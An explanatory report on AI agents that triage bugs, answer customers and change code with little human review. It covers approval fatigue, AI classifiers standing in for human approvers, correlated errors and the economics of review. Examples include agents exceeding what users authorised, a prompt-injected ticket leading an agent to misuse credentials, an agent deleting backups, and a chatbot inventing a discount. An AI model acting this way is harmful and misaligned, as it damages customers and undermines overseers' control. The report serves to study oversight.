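# AI agents on low-stakes work with little human review: bug triage, customer support and routine code changes

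## What it means for an AI agent to work without review

An AI agent is an AI model that can produce text and also take actions through software tools, such as sending a reply, issuing a refund or editing code. Companies and software projects use agents to sort bug reports, answer customers and make routine code changes, and some let the results take effect before anyone has looked at them. They defend this by saying that the work is low-stakes, meaning that a few errors would not do serious or lasting harm.

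The company or project that puts an agent to work is its deployer, which is often a different organisation from the developer of the underlying model. This report refers repeatedly to two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they publish data on how people use their agents. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

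Review means that a person checks a particular output or action before it takes effect. Checking the work afterwards, through samples, alarms or complaints, is monitoring. An agent that works without review may still have people monitoring it.

### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer makes it an agent by putting it inside a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are functions the model can use by writing a request in a set format. The program carries out each request, known as a tool call, and runs the model again with the result, until the model gives a final answer or the program stops.

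*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. For a support agent, looking up an order is perception, working out whether the purchase is still within the return period is reasoning, and paying the refund is action. Among the public tools Stein tracked, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so these figures reflect what people installed, which may differ from what their agents did.

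An agent's permissions are what its tools and credentials technically allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. If a deployer tells a support agent to refund no more than $50 but connects it to a payment tool without a limit, the agent has permission to refund any amount. Permissions are separate from autonomy, which is how far the agent proceeds without human direction. A deployer can stop reviewing an agent's work without changing its credentials, and the agent can then take the same actions as before without anyone checking them.

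Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, and that the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

### One support request and one bug report

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer support agent worked at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, in August 2024. When a customer opened a chat, software classified the problem as standard or non-standard. Non-standard problems went straight to a human worker. The agent handled the standard ones, which were fewer than a tenth of all chats at the time. It interpreted each message from the customer, chose the next step from the company's written procedures, carried it out and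 replied.

Each of these chats also has a human worker assigned to it, who is handling other customers at the same time. The worker can watch the agent's chat and take it over, but the agent does not wait for approval of each message. Because the worker can watch only part of what happens, a second program monitors the conversation and hands it to the worker if it finds signs that the problem is beyond the agent or that the customer is getting annoyed. This handover is called an escalation. At the end, the customer may leave a rating from one to five, and Alibaba records whether the same customer comes back about the same problem within seven days.

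Suppose a user of a photo-editing program reports that it crashes on large files. In bug triage, an agent reads the report, searches earlier reports for the same fault, judges how severe it is and assigns it to the team that maintains the file-handling code. In many projects the agent's work ends there. If the deployer also lets the agent attempt a repair, it reproduces the crash on a test machine, edits the code, runs the project's automated tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base. The change becomes part of the program when somebody accepts, or merges, the pull request.

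Even that last step can happen without a person. Yoon (2026) explains in *How much can you delegate to agents?* that the software company PostHog has an agent called StampHog that approves pull requests and passes any containing words from a list of risky terms to a human. In principle, a bug could be reported and fixed this way without a human reading either the report or the fix.

### Degrees of human involvement

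For decades, engineers have graded automation by how much of the work is left to the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the work covered here, most of the practical differences are among the levels closest to observer.

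In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action. Claude Code long worked roughly this way by default, requiring approval before it ran a command or modified a file.

A looser form of review requires approval for only some actions. By default, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

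With sample checks, the agent's work takes effect first and people review part of it later. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents, combine sample checks with approval. A second model scores each of the agent's responses for confidence, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

Finally, a deployer may choose to check the agent's work only after someone complains. A shop might let an agent answer questions about returns without anyone reading the transcripts, and learn of a wrong answer only when a customer disputes it.

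Long tasks lead deployers to review fewer of an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, and looser approval only for agents that have proved reliable.

### No review, checks by another AI, and review in name only

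People often call an agent "supervised" or "unsupervised" without saying which of several meanings they intend. With no review at all, any action the agent requests is carried out if its permissions allow it. Several coding agents offer this as a setting, which users call "YOLO mode".

In other products a second AI takes the place of the human approver. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex and illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old arrangement. The checking agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a human saw only three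 of the 10,000 actions.

Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit the project it is working on without a check, and sends most other actions to a classifier, a model whose only job is to allow or block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but had taken something the user said earlier as consent. Because 52 cases is a small sample, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

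Users cannot always choose whether to have such a check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that in Codex the AI check was off unless the user turned it on. In the Claude app, a separate product from Claude Code, it found no way to turn the check off except by revoking the agent's access to a tool.

Review is in name only when a human approves each action without paying real attention to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". The approval prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt displayed a command without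 its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged it. In 80, the user had switched approvals off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they approve without reading, since most commands are harmless and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they do read some things. Better evidence comes from the company's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, the text of one prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

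Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Other researchers found people more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions as they came up refused about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Participants who had written their own permission rules in advance refused only about 33% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. Much of the gap between 13.6% and 60% probably comes from the set-up, because a single bad command among dozens of routine ones is easy to miss. Routine work is more like the Anthropic experiment in this way. A deployer who replaces this kind of approval with an AI check, or with nothing, loses less protection than the word "review" implies.

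### Earlier automation

Unreviewed automation is much older than language models. Support desks have long used scripted chatbots, which match a customer's words to prepared answers, and routing rules that send any ticket with the word "invoice" to the billing team. On Taobao, a rule-based chatbot sorted questions before the agent arrived. In software, bots such as Dependabot and Renovate open a pull request whenever one of a project's libraries has a new version, and many projects merge these pull requests automatically if the tests pass.

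Rule-based systems make mistakes too, but someone wrote their rules in advance, and anyone can read them to find out what the system will do with a given input. An agent works out its own steps for each case. This lets it handle requests that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also means that nobody can list in advance the errors it might make.

### How common unreviewed operation is

Nobody has counted unreviewed agent actions across the economy. The closest attempt is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude models. A Claude model classified each call, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, which leaves 27% without one. The 73% is an upper bound, because hand checks showed that the classifier sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.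 However, deployers may have people check the work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which support agents send routinely. Human involvement fell as tasks grew more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Complexity is not the same as risk, but this pattern would be surprising if deployers reduced human involvement mainly where errors would do little harm.

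Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they partly replace reviewing actions in advance with watching the agent work. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. That month, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so those customers now have to opt in to approving each action.

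The volume of work is also rising. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. One person can't realistically follow every step of three agents.

*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) summarises a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals, which found that agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited what agents may do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier. So large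 a drop in one month may reflect a difference in who answered more than a change in policy. The 56% also includes organisations that only plan to allow such changes, so the share that already does is smaller.

Spending records provide the most direct challenge to the idea that agents already work alone on a large scale. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) reasons that agents working without people would do as much at weekends as on weekdays. Among customers of the payments company Ramp, Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The data fit that conclusion, but one of Kharazian's readers pointed out that customers write in mostly on weekdays, so an agent that closed every ticket by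 itself would also do little on Sundays.

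## When an error counts as cheap

The argument that low-stakes work can go unreviewed depends on how deployers measure the harm from an error and how many errors a reviewer would have caught.

### What low-stakes means

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), defined work as low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much by itself. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano was writing about AI systems that might try to seize resources from humans, but the definition applies equally well to a support desk.

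In his formal version, ρ is the most damage any single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before people can correct it. The situation is low-stakes when ρk, the total damage the system can do before correction, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 replies a day, a wrong reply costs at most $20, and the company takes five days to notice and fix a fault. Then k is 5,000, and the agent can do at most $100,000 of damage before the fix. The same work can therefore be low-stakes for a large retailer, which could absorb that loss, but not for a corner shop.

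If the company noticed faults within a day, the maximum damage would fall to $20,000. If a deployer never checks its agent's work, k has no upper limit, so by this definition the work is not low-stakes, however small each error is.

Correction also matters because it lets the system keep learning from its mistakes. Christiano argues that such a system's total loss, compared with a well-behaved system's, grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions would then cause roughly ten times the loss. The mathematics is proven for simpler models, and Christiano argues that neural networks should behave similarly. An agent that nobody corrects does not improve in this way, so if its error rate stays constant, a hundred times as many replies will contain a hundred times as many errors.

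Christiano thought that low-stakes decisions could still add up to harm. He describes a world in which no single decision does much damage, but things get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the definition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They argue that the agent is safe because its error rate stays below a fixed limit and its surroundings can tolerate errors at that rate. The second claim relies on the agent running in a datacentre that has no outside connection and that the developers reset after each period of work. These conditions keep the stakes low, so research done by the same agent with an open internet connection would need a different argument. Most support agents have no such barrier, since their replies go straight to customers.

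### The six premises

People usually justify skipping review by assuming that an error will be small, reversible, noticed soon, independent of other errors, and contained within the task, and that the deployer will bear the consequences. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

A support agent that sends the wrong tracking link wastes a few minutes of a customer's time. But errors can't all be treated as small if a few do far more harm than the typical one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful, because most of its algorithms learn by trying everything and seeing what works. A deployer who plans to let an agent run and fix its mistakes afterward makes the same assumption.

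Some errors cost little money but can't be undone. A company can take back a mistaken store credit, but it can't unsend an email that gives a customer's address to a stranger. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. When an error is irreversible, the deployer can use monitoring to find out what it has lost and perhaps prevent the next loss, but only a check or limit that applies before the action can prevent the first one. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this for fleets of agents. Their result follows almost directly from the assumption that detection comes after the action, but that assumption is accurate for unreviewed work.

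How soon a deployer notices an error depends largely on who suffers from it. Customers complain when a refund is too small but rarely when it is too large. When a triage agent closes a valid bug report as a duplicate, the person who filed it may give up. If errors like these go unnoticed, the agent keeps making them and the deployer's measured error rate is lower than the true rate.

Errors are independent when one wrong reply does not make the next more likely to be wrong. Errors that share a cause, such as an outdated policy page that the agent consults for every answer, occur together. Deployers who reason from an average error rate have to assume independence, but Christiano's definition does not depend on that assumption, because ρk already covers the case in which every decision before correction is wrong.

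An error is contained when it affects only the task at hand, such as a wrong label on a ticket. But if a prompt injection in the ticket leads the agent to use its credentials on another system, the damage depends on the agent's permissions, not on the ticket's importance.

Finally, customers or users may bear the loss instead of the deployer. A company can then correctly conclude that review would cost it more than the errors do, even if the total cost of the errors to everyone is far higher than the cost of review. Some deployers may count on an insurer to cover the rare large loss. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through American general liability and professional liability policies, and that most of the businesses concerned haven't checked their cover.

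### When review pays

A deployer can work out whether review is worth its cost from four quantities: the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong (p), the average loss from a wrong output (L), the share of errors that a reviewer catches (q), and the cost of reviewing one output (c).

Without review, the expected loss on each output is pL. With review, the deployer pays c every time and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − q)pL on average. Review is the cheaper choice when

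c + (1 − q)pL < pL, which simplifies to q·p·L > c.

If an agent gets 4% of its replies wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, each review has a 2.8% chance of catching an error (q·p = 0.028). At $3 per review, or five minutes of a worker who costs $36 an hour, review pays only when the average loss from an error exceeds $3 ÷ 0.028, or about $107. If a mistake costs $10, each review prevents an average of 28 cents of loss, so the deployer should send the replies unreviewed. Review is worth its $3 cost if a mistake costs $500, because it then prevents an average of $14 of loss.

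Over 10,000 replies, the $10 mistakes would cost $4,000 without review and $31,200 with it, counting the reviewers' time. The $500 mistakes would cost $200,000 without review and $90,000 with it. These sums leave out delays to customers and correct replies that reviewers wrongly reject, both of which raise the cost of review above c.

Factories have used a similar rule for decades. The quality engineer W. Edwards Deming argued that, under certain conditions, a manufacturer should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a defect, and otherwise inspect none. This is the same rule with a perfect inspector (q = 1). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* sets out the conditions, which are harder to meet with an AI agent. Deming assumed that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves and that any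 product with a defective part fails, so each defect that gets past inspection is found inside the factory, at a known repair cost. A support reply has no final test before it reaches the customer. Deming's manufacturer also tracks the share of defective parts continuously, but a deployer that has stopped checking its agent's work no longer knows p.

The error rate, p, can vary widely. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports that moderately capable agents produced defects in 49.8% of turns at first, and in 0.5% after the researchers engineered their context, the material an agent receives along with its task. With q and c unchanged, review is worth its cost when the loss from an error exceeds about $9 at the higher rate, or about $794 at the lower one. A company that measured its error rate in one setting and then moved the agent to another could be relying on a threshold that is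 wrong by a factor of about 90.

Agents with nearly equal error rates may need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At $3 a review, the difference is $2,880 for every 10,000 tasks. The second system's errors were probably easier to pick out in advance, so reviewers wasted less time on correct work. Escalation rules use the same reasoning to send a human only the cases where the expected loss is high.

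### What an average hides

The break-even rule uses only the average loss, but two agents with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose an agent sends one million replies, and each independently has a 4% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 40,000, with a standard deviation of about 196, so the total will almost certainly fall between 39,400 and 40,600. At $10 each, the errors cost about $400,000, which the deployer can budget for in advance.

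Now suppose that a single shared fault would make every reply wrong, and that without it every reply would be correct. If the chance of such a fault is 4%, the expected number of errors is again 40,000, but the actual number would be either zero, with a 96% chance, or one million, which would cost $10 million.

Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents does not remove this kind of risk. In their model, each agent's loss combines an individual part with a shock common to all agents. As the number of agents grows, the individual parts average out but the common part stays. They measure the remaining risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. For the million replies, the average over the worst 5% of cases is about 40,400 errors if errors are independent. With the shared fault, it is 800,000, because the fault is present in four-fifths of those cases.

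If the company notices and fixes the fault after 5,000 replies, 5,000 customers get a wrong answer instead of a million. A reviewer should notice it easily, since even a small sample of replies would contain the error many times. But a reviewer who checks replies against the same outdated policy page as the agent would approve them all.

Copies of an agent within one company can easily share faults, because they have the same model, instructions and reference material. Using a second company's model as a check helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar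 errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used to mark the others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would distort these correlations.

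*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such numbers can mislead. If some questions are hard, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. This is a fair point about the cause of the overlap, and it matters for the total number of errors, because hard questions that arrive at random don't produce a sudden wave of them. But customers often ask the same hard question at the same time, for example after an outage. And a deployer that relies on one model to check another has a problem whatever causes the overlap, because the checker is least reliable on the questions the agent is most likely to get wrong.

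Insurers see correlated losses as the main difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from a single AI provider's error.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% figure for q was an assumption, and most of the evidence suggests it is generous. People tend to check an automated system less closely once they rely on it, which psychologists call automation complacency.

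Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring properly when a system has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that plants should use alarms rather than people to detect rare faults. Someone who reads one drafted reply after another has more to do than a plant operator, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly, but a long run of good replies probably still makes the reader check less carefully.

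*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. The Taobao workers who watch an agent's chat while serving other customers are in this position.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so participants had to read the code or try an example with a refund to notice. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed the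 defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but it was often too general to help, such as running the supplied example again. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it.

Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is suggestive at most. If it holds up, it matters a good deal for routine work, where a 4% error rate means an average of 24 correct outputs for every wrong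 one.

One participant explained that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve much effort. Giving such tasks less attention is sensible, but it means that a deployer who labels work as low-stakes can't assume reviewers will catch errors at the rate they would on important work.

The table shows how the break-even loss changes with q, keeping the 4% error rate and the $3 review.

| Reviewers | Errors caught (q) | Review pays above a loss of about |
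|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 70% | $107 |
| Advanced programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 57% | $131 |
| All participants (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39% | $190 |
| Beginners (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 17% | $450 |
| Testers shown a dangerous command (Anthropic) | 13.6% | $551 |

Better tools do not necessarily raise q. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking an agent's work and found that they missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Faster checking is still useful. If it cut the cost of a review from $3 to $2, the break-even loss in the original example would fall from $107 to $71.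 The extra confidence is a drawback, because accuracy did not improve with it.

All these estimates come from experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Real reviewers know their product and live with the consequences of their decisions, which should help them. But two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than someone approving support replies all afternoon. The true figure for routine work may well be below 39%.

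### Whether weak review is better than none

A reviewer who catches 39% of errors, or even 14%, still catches some. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, so a deployer that stops using imperfect reviewers may have little to replace them with.

The objection is right when review is very cheap. If approving an action takes a few seconds and costs 10 cents, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors is worth paying for when a mistake would cost more than about $18. At $3 a review, the same reviewer isn't worth paying for even with the $500 mistake, because each review prevents only $2.72 of loss on average.

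Weak review can also use up attention that would do more good elsewhere. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, an error would cause a $10 loss in 950 of them and a $500 loss in the other 50. Errors occur in 4% of each group, and each review costs $3. A tired reviewer who reads all 1,000 and catches 30% of the errors prevents $414 of loss at a cost of $3,000. A reviewer who reads only the 50 important ones and catches 70% prevents $700 at a cost of $150. The catch rates are invented, but it is realistic that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they have more to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex, and adds that this can happen unnoticed long before a serious failure gets through.

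A manager who believes that reviewers catch most errors may also give the agent wider permissions or monitor it less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, however, that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking at outputs alone and need to be involved while the agent works. If the manager removes a $50 refund limit because of review, and would otherwise have kept it, weak review has made things worse. Weak review is better than none when it is cheap and nobody relaxes another safeguard because of it. A deployer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones and counting how many they find.

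### Three hard cases

A triage agent reads a report that a program crashes on a malformed file and labels it as a minor bug. Usually the mistake wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, worth, say, $10. Occasionally the crash is a sign of a security flaw that attackers can use. If one mislabelled report in 1,000 leads to a loss of $1 million and the rest cost $10 each, the average loss is about $1,010, nearly ten times the break-even figure. A deployer that reviewed 100 past mislabelled reports would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the expensive ones. Developers rarely reread minor reports, so the error is also hard to notice, and much of the loss falls on the program's users.

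In another case, a customer whose mother has died asks an airline's support agent whether she can claim the reduced bereavement fare after her trip. The agent says yes, but the airline requires passengers to apply before they travel, so she pays $600 more than she needed to. Suppose one customer in ten disputes such a mistake and gets the money back. The airline's average loss is then $60, below the $107 threshold, so it saves money by skipping review if it counts only its own losses. The customer and the airline together lose an average of $600, well above the threshold. The error also may not be independent, since an agent that has the rule wrong is likely to repeat it to everyone who asks. A refund doesn't fully reverse the error for someone who had to argue over a fare in the weeks after a funeral. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented, according to The Decoder,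 but only after a customer took it to court.

The last case is a one-line change to a configuration file. The line sets how many days a company keeps its backups, and an agent asked to reduce storage costs changes it from 30 to 3. The automated tests pass because the program still runs as before. That night the system deletes 27 days of backups for every customer. A developer can restore the old setting in seconds the next morning, but this does not recover the backups. The number of lines in a change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do. Changing the colour of a button may also take one line, and that edit satisfies all six premises, but a company that exempts short changes from review would review neither.

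## Sorting bug reports without a human check

Bug triage seems well suited to unreviewed work, because the agent only sorts reports and a person usually reads each one again before anyone changes the code. How soon a deployer notices a triage error, though, depends on which decision the agent got wrong. If the agent sends a report of a crash in the file-handling code to the printing team, that team will notice and pass it on. But if the agent closes the report as a duplicate or as noise, nobody else has much reason to open it.

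Software projects automated parts of triage long before language models, using text classifiers that learn from past reports which words go with each label. Mozilla described one called BugBug in *Teaching machines to triage Firefox bugs* (2019). BugBug learned from about 100,000 bugs to predict which component, or part of the program, a new one belongs to. It assigns a component only when its confidence exceeds 60%. In Mozilla's test, more than 80% of its assignments were correct.

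A language model needs no such training. The deployer gives it the report, the project's criteria and some past examples. An agent can also search the code or run the program to reproduce the fault.

### Validity and duplicates

A bug report is invalid if, for example, it describes intended behaviour or a fault that does not exist. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested models on reports from HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. GPT-5 recognised only 28% of the invalid reports and rejected 9% of the valid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, but 86% of the reports were valid, so a program that accepted every report would have been more accurate.

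The researchers then gave GPT-5 similar past reports to compare, with the reasons for any rejections. They tried this only on reports about leaked information. GPT-5 caught 86% of the invalid reports, up from 29% without the examples, but it still rejected 11% of the valid ones, down only slightly from 13%.

These figures treat human reviewers' decisions as correct, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reviewers' mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes, and in 60% of them the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome.

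In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 75 bug reports from a firmware project. They told the models to treat a report as valid when in doubt. The best set-up found one of the four invalid reports on average, and the others found none. Treating doubtful reports as valid leaves maintainers with more invalid reports to read, but it loses fewer real bugs.

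To find duplicates, software usually retrieves a few similar earlier reports, and a model then judges whether any has the same cause. In *TianoForge*, nearly every model found one of the two known duplicate pairs. The true detection rate may be lower, because the researchers found those pairs by checking reports the models had flagged and so would not have counted a duplicate that every model missed.

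What a system does after it finds a match matters as much as how accurate its matching is. GitHub, which hosts code and bug reports for many projects, previewed a cautious design in *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026). It shows up to three possible matches to the person filing the report, who can read them or carry on. A false match then takes a minute of the reporter's time, whereas a bot that closes the report on the same evidence could cause it to be lost. In the public repository for Claude Code, bots had closed about 9,990 reports as duplicates, or 37.5% of all closures, according to AI Productivity.

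### Severity

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) had eight models score 240 security reports on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10 that is divided into levels such as low, medium and high. The best prompting set-up chose the right level for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39% for a program that always answered "medium". Most errors overstated severity. Every set-up scored at least 45% of reports too high, and when the prompt included an example report, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

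Feng and colleagues trace this to the way people write reports. Reporters describe what a flaw could lead to, but CVSS counts only what the report demonstrates. A low score also requires evidence that nothing worse can happen, which reports rarely contain. Most of the models are old, but a newer one made the same kind of mistake. Given a report that users could change an email address without a password, it scored the flaw as if an attacker could take over the account.

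Scoring urgency too high also causes problems. If an agent marks half of all reports as urgent, maintainers can no longer use the label to find the ones that are.

Models can also miss serious bugs. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) trained the small open model Llama 3 on reports from Eclipse, a programming tool. It found only 36% of the critical ones, and overall it did no better than CodeBERT, an older model about a sixtieth of its size. However, the human labels are an unreliable measure of the models' accuracy. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of duplicate reports, which describe the same problem, had different severity labels.

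### Assignment

Published accuracy for choosing who should handle a bug ranges from about 1% to 97%. In *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rank developers. Its first choice was right for 15.6% of Eclipse reports and 1.3% of Mozilla reports. Its top ten included the right developer for 47.5% of Eclipse reports and 75.3% of Mozilla reports, so it could help a human choose but should not assign bugs by itself.

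The 97% comes from *TianoForge*, where GPT-5.5 assigned 37 reports. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, but its task was also easier because it could choose only among developers who had handled one of those 37 reports, and its instructions included hints about who usually dealt with which part of the code. If the model named anyone else, the software gave the report to the first developer on the list, which is a poor fallback.

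Assignment errors are the most likely to be noticed soon, because the person who receives the wrong bug wants to get rid of it. These errors still recur. *Reducing Bug Triaging Confusion* examined 124,477 Mozilla bugs and found that wrong component assignments were common and that most of them repeated earlier mistakes. Some followed a wrong suggestion from BugBug.

A confidence cut-off helps only if the agent is unsure when it should be. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tested this with support tickets. The researchers deleted the rule for which team handled a certain request and left a note that the company had not yet decided. Agents should have left the team open, but did so in only 8 of 70 attempts. In 57, they sent the ticket to the same plausible but wrong team. The AI models that built the agents had already written that guess into them, so the agents showed no uncertainty for a cut-off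 to detect.

### What the reporter is told

The reporter is often the only person who will look at a closed report again, so the closing message can also help find errors. Someone told only that a report is "invalid" has no stated reason to dispute. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that a member of the security team will confirm that a human has seen the report, and that the team will explain any rejection. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) proposes automating part of this process by sorting invalid reports according to cause and suggesting a remedy that needs no code change. If the remedy fails, the reporter has a specific reason to object.

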